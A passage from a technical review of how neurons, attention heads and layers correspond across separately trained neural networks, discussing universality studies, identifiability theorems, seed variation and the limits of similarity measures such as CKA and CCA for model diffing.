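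They then trained 50 networks from different seeds. These two representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The researchers call this "weak universality", meaning that the same principles apply to all the networks, but which features and circuits a network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

If one network uses a representation that another lacks, the neurons that serve it have no proper counterpart in the other network. The entries of different basic representations are uncorrelated over the whole group, so linear maps cannot convert one into another. Superposition does not explain the absence, because each working neuron served only one representation and the researchers could not extract the matrices of representations that the network had not learned.

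These tasks may exaggerate how arbitrary training is. For addition modulo a prime number, each representation corresponds to a different step size around the circle. Multiplying every number by the same constant changes one step size into another without changing the task, so all the step sizes are equally good and only chance can determine which ones a network learns. Ordinary language has no exact symmetry of this kind. The rearrangement task is better evidence because its representations differ in size and usefulness, yet the random seed still affected which ones the networks learned.

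Researchers also disagree about how these networks work. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and, according to a later summary by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, found that they use cosets instead of multiplying matrices. Cosets divide a group into classes of equal size. With a modulus of 12, for example, the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 form a coset. If two teams interpret such small networks differently, comparing the algorithms of two large ones will be much harder. The finding that networks vary between seeds does not depend on which interpretation is right, because Chughtai and colleagues measured that variation from the representations present in the networks' outputs.

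### Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, for example, it is enough to know that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 for 1, 4, 7 and 10, and dividing by 4 does so for 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both lists, so it is the answer.

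A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful exact classes of this kind. But if a neuron's activity rises and falls as a wave around one of the circles, the neuron fires only for numbers that are close together on that circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Waves of different frequencies produce different sets, and adding several waves together gives the right answer the highest score.

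They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give a 95 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in trained networks.

The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza designs. A single wave described nearly every neuron in the first layer, and replacing the neurons with fitted waves generally preserved the networks' accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. The evidence beyond modular addition is weaker. For rearrangements, it comes from the earlier coset study, and for other groups the theory is still a conjecture.

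McCracken and colleagues are right about the general strategy, which is to narrow down the answer with several waves and combine the results. Zhong and colleagues are right that the circuits carrying out this strategy differ. This is conceded in the reply, by analogy with two programs that run the same search but have different machine code because they use different data structures. Chughtai and colleagues are right that the seed affects which members of the family a network learns.

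A shared strategy is of little direct help for diffing. McCracken and colleagues show that neurons with different frequencies are alike by relabeling the input numbers, which makes the waves look the same. But a diff has to give both networks the same inputs, and without the relabeling those neurons fire for different numbers. A reviewer could compare the two networks' lists of frequencies instead, but only after working out both algorithms.

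### When equal outputs force similar activations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically whether such differences would disappear if two networks' outputs were similar enough. It studies a class of models that includes most language models. At its last layer, such a model has a vector f(x) for the text x and a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

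The starting point is an earlier theorem with two main conditions. The networks must assign exactly the same probability to every token after every text. Their vectors must also satisfy a diversity condition, which means they vary in every direction of the space. Under these conditions, one fixed invertible matrix converts the second network's vectors f′(x) into the first network's f(x).

The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and a reference token y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Choose as many tokens as the space has dimensions and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) in the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second network. Equal probabilities then imply

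Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

If L is invertible, multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) as a fixed matrix times f′(x).

The theorem is weaker than the rotation view because its matrix can stretch the space as well as rotate it. The theorem also applies only to the last layer. The earlier layers can have any design, so two networks could compute in entirely different ways and still satisfy the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

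Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, and a counterexample shows that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee that a linear map can convert one network's representations into the other's. Suppose one network arranges the labels around a circle, with the inputs for each label clustered near it. A second network uses the same positions but puts the labels in a different order. Both networks can assign every input to its correct label, and their probabilities become almost identical as they become more confident. But for most pairs of orders, no linear map converts one arrangement into the other, because each label has different neighbours.

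The researchers measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the gaps between two sets of log-probabilities, weighted by each label's probability. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation under the best linear maps, which is 1 when the two sets of activations are linearly related, stayed at or below 0.001.

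Trained networks can show the same pattern. In one image classifier, Nielsen and colleagues found the cluster for trucks between those for cars and ships, but in a retrained copy it was between those for cars and horses. The average correlation was 0.55. However, they had limited the last layer to two dimensions, which crowds the ten classes together, and the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, far from zero. The counterexample needs more labels than dimensions. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, but the paper does not demonstrate the effect in a language model.

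KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to labels to which both networks assign very low probabilities, even though those probabilities help determine where the vectors lie. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities for likely and unlikely labels alike. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This theorem needs a somewhat stronger diversity condition and excludes cases such as two labels that are equally probable for every input. The bound is also loose, since with 1,000 dimensions it is informative only if ε is below 0.0005.

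A sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves similar guarantees for a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the networks' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability falls below some minimum. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that minimum can be at most 1/50,000. Even at that value, the guarantee only limits the squared logit distance to about 23 million times the divergence, which is too loose to be useful in practice. The sequel also reports that image models trained to match a teacher model's logits preserved its internal structure better than those trained to minimise KL divergence from it.

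### Agreement depends on the test inputs

The exact theorem assumes that two networks agree on every input, but researchers can test only some inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that a single test set can be misleading. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

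*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the randomness of fine-tuning, so they were not independently trained. It also cites later work which found that the models that relied on syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. The study therefore shows that networks can come to behave differently even when their parts correspond because they came from the same pretrained model.

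Smaller models show similar splits. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify sequences of brackets. Some learned to check that the brackets were properly nested, while others checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers for ")(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), models trained on a grammatical task had consistent training loss and accuracy on ordinary test data across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on a rule based on either sentence structure or word order, while others kept switching between the two.

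The most direct test with independent pretraining is by Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text described geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as distances, but never gave their coordinates. The final losses were all within 5 per cent of each other. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and the models were tested on combinations of cities from both groups.

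On new examples of the familiar kind, median accuracy was 0.89. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and models that failed there often did as well on the familiar kind as those that succeeded. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

This is hard to explain if the networks are only reordered or rotated copies, since reordering a network does not affect its later training and rotating it does so only through the optimiser. Superposition is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the way a network mixes its features could affect how well fine-tuning can use them.

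To test whether internal differences caused the gap, Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's activations at the fifth layer, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs made their predictions more similar to the good model's, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.07.

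These models are tiny, and results from larger ones suggest that seeds usually matter less. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein compared 50 training runs of Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training dynamics were highly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. But models that behave consistently in pretraining may still respond differently to new training. Yang and Park repeated their transfer experiment with separately pretrained Pythia models, using questions that require combining two facts. At 160 million parameters, copying a stronger model's activations into a weaker one raised the weaker model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions to 0.403, compared with 0.256 when it received its own activations. Only copying in the deep layers produced this gain, which suggests that the differences that mattered for the task were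 in those layers.

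## How many neurons and attention heads have counterparts

The four explanations predict different results when researchers look for counterparts one component at a time. If separately trained networks differ only in the order of their neurons, almost every neuron should have a counterpart that responds almost identically. If the networks hold the same information along arbitrary axes, a neuron should resemble the other network's neurons no more than it resembles random mixtures of them. Under superposition, only neurons that carry a single feature should have counterparts. If the networks compute in different ways, some neurons should be impossible to reproduce even by combining many neurons from the other network.

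The counts depend heavily on the rules for counting. Letting several neurons share one partner yields more matches than requiring separate partners, and a correlation of 0.5 means little without a measurement of the correlation expected by chance.

### Image classifiers, layer by layer

Li and colleagues made an early count of matching neurons in their four image classifiers. All four follow AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole image. They recorded every neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation images and correlated the neurons of one network with those in the same layer of another. They then matched neurons in two ways. One was the one-to-one matching described earlier, and the other was a looser rule called semi-matching, which pairs each neuron with the one it correlates with most, even if several neurons share a partner.

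In the first layer, the two rules chose the same partner for most neurons. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. Agreement was much weaker in the deeper layers:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 | Lowest error when predicting a neuron from a blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.38 |
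| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.44 |

The figures for neurons without partners come from one pair of networks, and Li and colleagues give no chance baseline. But chance can only raise a neuron's best correlation, so a baseline would make the fourth layer's matches look weaker. Using correlation as the measure probably made little difference. When the researchers switched to mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

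The last column shows whether several neurons together can replace a missing counterpart. Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron from all the neurons in the same layer of the other network, with a penalty that pushes most of the map's weights to zero. A prediction that ignored the other network would have an error of roughly 0.5. In the first layer, a map that used an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction had an error of 0.24. In the second layer, a map that used an average of 2.5 neurons had an error of 0.39, not much worse than the best map's.

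The researchers then grouped neurons that predicted each other well. In the first layer, for example, they found groups of four neurons in each network that cover the same small subspace but divide it along different directions. They conclude that the networks share such subspaces but not the basis vectors. A reviewer could compare two such groups as wholes, although no single neuron in them has an exact partner.

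From the third layer on, even the best of the trained maps predicted poorly. The networks may have learned different things, or training may have failed to find the best map. In the fourth layer, adding a light penalty reduced the error from 0.478 to 0.423. A map without a penalty can represent everything that a penalised one can, so training without the penalty had evidently not found the best map, and the lowest achievable errors may be below those in the table.

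### Matching whole groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of a shared subspace into an exact definition. They describe each neuron v by a vector z_v that lists its activations on many inputs. A set X of neurons in one network matches a set Y in the other if

dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε·|z_x| for every neuron x in X,

and if the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Here span(z_Y) contains every weighted blend of the neurons in Y, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.5, for example, a blend may leave up to a quarter of a neuron's squared length unexplained.

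An elimination procedure finds the largest match in a layer. It starts with all the layer's neurons in both networks and discards any neuron that no combination of the other network's remaining neurons can reproduce. It repeats this until there are no more neurons to discard. The score is the share of neurons that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five copies each of several VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and averaged the scores over all pairs. In most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks almost zero. Layers close to the input or the output often scored higher. The researchers attribute this to the shared input images, the small number of weights in early filters, and the need for accurate networks to produce similar outputs. They also looked for matches that do not break down into smaller ones. Even near the input and output, few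 of these matches involved only a small number of neurons, so almost no single neuron or small group had a counterpart of its own.

This is less overlap than the small shared groups that Li and colleagues found, but the definition is also much stricter. Once the procedure discards a neuron, it may also discard neurons in the other network that depended on it, and so on. Superposition would also produce a score of zero. In the earlier example of two networks with the same six features in three neurons, the procedure would discard every neuron at any tolerance below 0.71. A score near zero therefore cannot distinguish networks with different features from networks that mix the same features differently. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks really differ or the measure is poor.

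### Trained networks compared with untrained ones

Brown, Vyas and Bansal supplied one of the missing baselines in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) by matching untrained networks. They also trained pairs of ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 in the same way as *REPAIR*, at up to 32 times the usual width, and averaged the correlation of one-to-one matched neurons over all layers.

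The average correlation hardly changed with width, although the loss barrier between matched networks fell. This does not fit well with the reordering view, whose defenders expect wide networks to agree more closely. Brown and colleagues attribute the falling barrier to wide networks' tolerance of noise. When they averaged a trained network with a random, untrained one whose weights were equally large, wider networks lost less accuracy. Their explanation fits the later finding by Ito and colleagues that very wide networks can be averaged without matching.

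Two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. A possible reason is that random neurons respond to broad properties of an image, such as its brightness, while training makes neurons selective in ways that vary from run to run. So a moderate correlation between trained neurons is weak evidence that both networks learned the same thing. Training could still make a few pairs of neurons nearly identical while lowering the average match across all neurons.

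Brown and colleagues also tested whether any set of axes would work equally well. They took a small image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random rotation to the inputs of the first layer's non-linear functions, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the errors were about as high as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. The network's performance therefore depends on its axes, but separate training runs do not produce the same ones.

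Neurons correspond more closely when networks share some weights. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The matched neurons then correlated much more strongly, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. However, networks that share blocks are no longer independently trained.

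Khosla and Williams (2023) are more optimistic in *Soft Matching Distance*. They report that the tuning of single neurons, meaning how strongly each responds to different inputs, agrees across networks more than chance would predict, both in deep layers of artificial networks and in biological networks. The two papers can both be right because their claims require different amounts of agreement. A correlation of 0.4, which *REPAIR* found to be typical of matched neurons, can be well above chance and still be far too low for the networks to share a set of axes.

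The measure that Khosla and Williams use extends one-to-one matching to networks of different widths. Each neuron of a network with N neurons has a weight of 1/N, which it can divide among several partners. The score is

max over P of Σ P_ij · r_ij,

where r_ij is the correlation between neuron i of one network and neuron j of the other, and P_ij is the weight assigned to that pair. Every neuron in both networks must use up exactly its own weight. If the networks are equally wide, the score equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

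An example shows how semi-matching, the looser rule, can mislead. Networks X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X correlates with any in Y. Network Z has six neurons, which copy those of X and Y. Under semi-matching, X and Y each have a perfect similarity of 1 to Z, although their similarity to each other is 0. Soft matching can assign only half of each X neuron's weight to its copy in Z, so the similarity between X and Z is 0.5. Semi-matching can therefore make wide networks look too similar to other networks. The main studies of language models all let components share a partner, as semi-matching does.

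### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted counterparts among five copies of GPT-2 small and among five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the most correlated neuron, in any layer, in each of the other four copies of the same size. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies covers almost ten billion pairs.

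With so many candidates, some will correlate well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying the activations in each layer of the other copies by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. This gives as many candidates as before, but each is a random mixture of neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four other copies. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

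A neuron whose best partner has a correlation of 0.8 passes if the best mixture reaches only 0.25, since the excess of 0.55 is above the 0.5 threshold. It fails if the best mixture reaches 0.4. The criterion directly tests whether neurons are special, because if the axes of a layer were arbitrary, real neurons would do no better than mixtures and the excess would be near zero. It also excludes some neurons that have close partners. If a neuron follows a signal that dominates its layer, random mixtures will contain that signal too, which raises the baseline, and no neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can pass.

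In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but say the question is open. Size alone probably does not explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has about as many neurons as GPT-2 small but a share close to that of GPT-2 medium.

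Whether a neuron has a counterpart depends little on which copies the researchers compare. A neuron's best correlation in the most similar copy was, on average, only 0.049 higher than in the least similar copy. A neuron without a counterpart in one copy will usually lack one in the others too, so training a few more copies would probably not help much.

Universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights. They are inactive on most tokens but occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single feature. The activations of other neurons usually follow something close to a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would.

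Gurnee and colleagues could explain many of the universal neurons. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Some are easier to describe by their effects. One raises the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050, and others can switch an attention head off by directing its attention to the start of the text.

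Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates within their own network. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text. The 1,253 neurons therefore probably perform far fewer distinct roles, and the choice of which near-duplicates to pair across networks may be arbitrary. Subtracting one neuron's activations from its counterpart's can fail even for universal neurons, because at a correlation of 0.75 the difference still has half the variance of either neuron.

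### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens of text. Universal neurons made up 4.74 per cent of the total after 100,000 steps, 5.56 per cent after 200,000 and 5.71 per cent after 300,000. These percentages are averages of comparisons between two copies at a time, so they are not exactly comparable with the 4.16 per cent above. Most of the universal neurons were already present at the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, so these results don't show when they first appeared.

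The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the threshold. After 300,000 steps, 11.33 per cent of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4, and 2.41 per cent had one above 0.6. No natural gap separates universal neurons from the rest, so "universal" means above a chosen cutoff on a continuous scale.

More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90 per cent in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable. This suggests that once a neuron has a role shared across networks, it usually keeps it.

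Nandan and colleagues then set the output of all the universal neurons to zero. The model's predictions changed substantially and its loss rose. Removing universal neurons from the first layer alone had a much larger effect than removing them from any deeper layer. Removing non-universal neurons changed little.

This last comparison is hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues describe it as removing all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95 per cent of the total. A language model is very unlikely to perform almost as well after losing that many neurons, so the comparison group was probably a smaller sample, but the paper does not make its size clear. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, and removing any neuron with large weights is likely to do more damage. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similar weights from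 the same layers.

### Attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran a much larger experiment on attention heads. They trained small GPT-style models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without neurons, and with two different optimisers. They trained each of these 24 configurations from 50 seeds. They also trained two 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small from 5 seeds each, bringing the total to 26 configurations and 1,210 networks.

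For every prompt, an attention head produces a table showing how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. The rows and columns stand for tokens, so researchers can compare tables from two networks without aligning coordinates. To measure how similar two heads are, Bali and colleagues treated each table as one long vector and averaged the cosine between the two heads' vectors over 100 prompts. To calculate a head's stability, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run and averaged those similarities.

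In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually near the middle. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

The figure of 0.70 is difficult to judge because the study has no chance baseline, and even unrelated attention patterns can be fairly similar. Suppose that one head attends only to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. For a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their tables is

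√(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/n.

The score expected by chance is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. The prompts in the main experiment had roughly 15 to 80 tokens, so 0.70 is probably above chance, but chance is well above zero. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises it further. Bali and colleagues also found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but at least part of the fall may be due to the chance score itself falling as prompts get longer.

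Part of the dip in the middle layers may have a similar cause. Heads in the early and late layers closely resemble other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If a head resembles all the others in its layer, it will easily match some head in another network, whether or not the two specifically correspond. Bali and colleagues measured each head's similarity to the others in its layer, which would be a useful baseline, but did not subtract it.

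The score also doesn't provide the one-to-one map that a diff needs, because several heads can have the same best match even when stability is perfect. And an attention table shows which tokens a head reads from, but not what information it copies or what it writes to the residual stream. Two heads could attend to the same noun while one passes on its meaning and the other passes on only whether it is plural.

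Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without neurons, while prediction quality hardly changed. The researchers tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, although it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Developers of large language models commonly use AdamW already, so the results with Adam may understate how stable those models' heads are.

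Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions. This would make diffing harder, because the heads that matter most would be the hardest to match. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and each was computed from only 8 to 16 heads.

The researchers scored the residual stream with CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations, and the heads by the cosine between attention tables. The residual stream scored higher, but the two scales are not comparable, so this does not show that it varies less between seeds.

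### Recurring types without fixed positions

Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research that found two kinds of attention head, induction heads and successor heads, to recur across language models. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the current token is "Harry", the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes it a more likely next token. Successor heads map an item to the next in its series, such as Monday to Tuesday.

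Having the same type of head in two models is a much weaker correspondence than having a counterpart for every head. Two separately trained models may both have induction heads, but in different numbers and at different positions. By contrast, the fine-tuned models that Prakash and colleagues studied largely kept their object-tracking heads in place.

The depth of matching heads and neurons is more consistent across networks than their position within a layer. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most of the best matches were still at a similar depth, with more spread among the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the same tendency for neurons. They also found that in the second half of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common with depth until, near the very end, neurons that lower such probabilities become much more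 numerous. This pattern was very similar in all five copies of the model.

A reviewer can therefore look for each type separately in both models and compare the results. Induction heads, for example, should be identifiable by their behavior on repeated text. The reviewer could then check whether one model has more of them, or whether removing them damages one model more than the other. But this works only for types that someone has already described, and a safety reviewer also needs to find mechanisms nobody has thought to look for.

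### Which views the counts support

The strict reordering view is inconsistent with these counts, at least for networks of ordinary size. It predicts that most neurons have near-perfect counterparts, but in the fourth layer of the AlexNet-style networks, 92 per cent lacked even a moderate one. Wider networks might still match better in principle, since Brown and colleagues accept that infinitely wide networks would agree, but they saw no sign of this at 32 times the usual width.

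The universal neurons are equally strong evidence against the idea that neurons' axes are arbitrary, because random mixtures of neurons matched them much less closely. This does not refute the rotation view of the residual stream, because the stream has no neurons of its own and none of these studies matched its individual coordinates.

Superposition explains the pattern in GPT-2 better than the other views. It predicts that the neurons with partners will be those that respond to one thing, and universal neurons mostly fit that description. But a neuron that detects something only one network has learned would also lack a partner, even if its role is clear. Counting matches cannot separate these neurons from those that respond to several things, and the two kinds could together account for up to 98.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium. The question is even more open for attention heads,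 because none of these studies compared the outputs of matched heads.

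## What similarity scores can and cannot show

Matching components one at a time leaves most of a network unpaired, so many researchers compare whole layers instead. They run two networks on the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and compute a representational similarity measure, a single score for how alike the two sets of activations are. Computing this score doesn't require matching individual neurons. But simple examples show that two layers can score high when their parts don't correspond, and low when they do.

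### Three common measures

Let X hold the activations of a layer in one network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the activations of a layer in the other network on the same inputs. Every column has a mean of zero. The two layers can have different widths.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

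Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. For each network, RSA builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two tables. If both networks respond to cats much as they respond to dogs, and quite differently to trucks, the tables will be similar regardless of which neurons produce the responses.

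Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its usual form, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula also equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which are tables of similarities between inputs like those in RSA.

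### What the measures ignore

| Measure | Reordering | Rotation | Rescaling the whole layer | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one neuron matching | Ignored | Changes the score | Ignored | Changes the score |
| RSA (with inner products) | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Changes the score |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Changes the score |
| CCA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

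Researchers want a measure to ignore reordering, because separately trained networks have their neurons in unrelated orders. But a measure that ignores a change cannot show where it happened, and even a perfect CKA score does not show that any neuron has a counterpart. In the earlier example of two coordinates turned by 45 degrees, no one-to-one matching gave a correlation above 0.71. The CKA score for the same pair is exactly 1, because the four squared correlations in the numerator add up to 2 and the denominator is also 2.

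CCA ignores the most differences between layers, which can make it useless. If a layer has at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs, a weighted sum of its neurons can match any list of values, one per input, even random noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every such layer. They also argue that such a measure discards real information, since the directions in which activations vary most tend to be similar across separately trained networks.

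In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) describe similarity as depending on which maps an observer may use to compare two layers. The layers can look different if only rotations are allowed but identical if more flexible maps are allowed. They also prove that if two layers contain exactly the same information about the input, they are equally informative for every task that depends on that input. Two networks can do the same task equally well without containing the same information, because they can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task.

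### Identifying the same layer in two networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the measures could identify corresponding layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each starting from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They later repeated the test with translation transformers, whose encoders have 12 sublayers.

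| Measure | Correct, image classifiers | Correct, transformers (after each residual addition) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |

The results in the first column made CKA popular. On the image classifiers, CCA did no better than guessing, which would be right about 11 per cent of the time. The second column shows that CKA's advantage does not carry over to every architecture. On the transformers, the squared version of CCA beat linear CKA on activations from three of the four points tested in each sublayer.

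CKA and CCA weight directions differently. CKA compares every principal component (a direction along which activations vary) of one layer with every principal component of the other, and multiplies each pair's agreement by the variances of both components. CCA gives every direction the same weight, so in a layer with thousands of weak directions, chance agreement among them can outweigh agreement among the strong ones. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has neurons, which may be why CCA did well there.

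The test shows which depths correspond in two networks. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different depths, and found that the extra layers of a deeper network seem to fit between those of a shallower one. A reviewer with two such models could use CKA to choose which layers to compare.

Similarity scores are much less informative about individual neurons. As layers became wider, the CKA between separately trained networks approached 1, but Brown and colleagues found that the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed. The two studies used different image classifiers, but their results are compatible because two layers can be similar along their strongest directions without having matching neurons. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of the two ten-layer classifiers, which have 64 neurons each, shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the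 number of image classes.

### A few strong directions can decide the score

CKA can be much higher for two layers that have only one of their 1,000 neurons in common than for two layers that have 999 in common. Suppose the neurons in each layer are uncorrelated, and one has a standard deviation of 20 while the others have a standard deviation of 1. If the high-variance neurons are identical and the other 999 are unrelated, CKA is 160,000/160,999, or 0.994. If the high-variance neurons are unrelated and the other 999 are identical, CKA is 999/160,999, or 0.006.

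Real networks can come close to this. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found image networks in which a few inputs with very large activations dominated the first principal component. As that component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. The outlier coordinates in the residual streams of large language models could have a similar effect.

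*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that moving some of the points in a set of activations a long way in one direction can reduce the CKA between the original and altered sets to almost nothing. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the move has no effect on the rest of the network. Moving a single point can be enough. By the paper's formula, as one typical point out of 10,000 moves further away, CKA approaches √d/10,000, where d is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With d = 100, the limit is 0.001.

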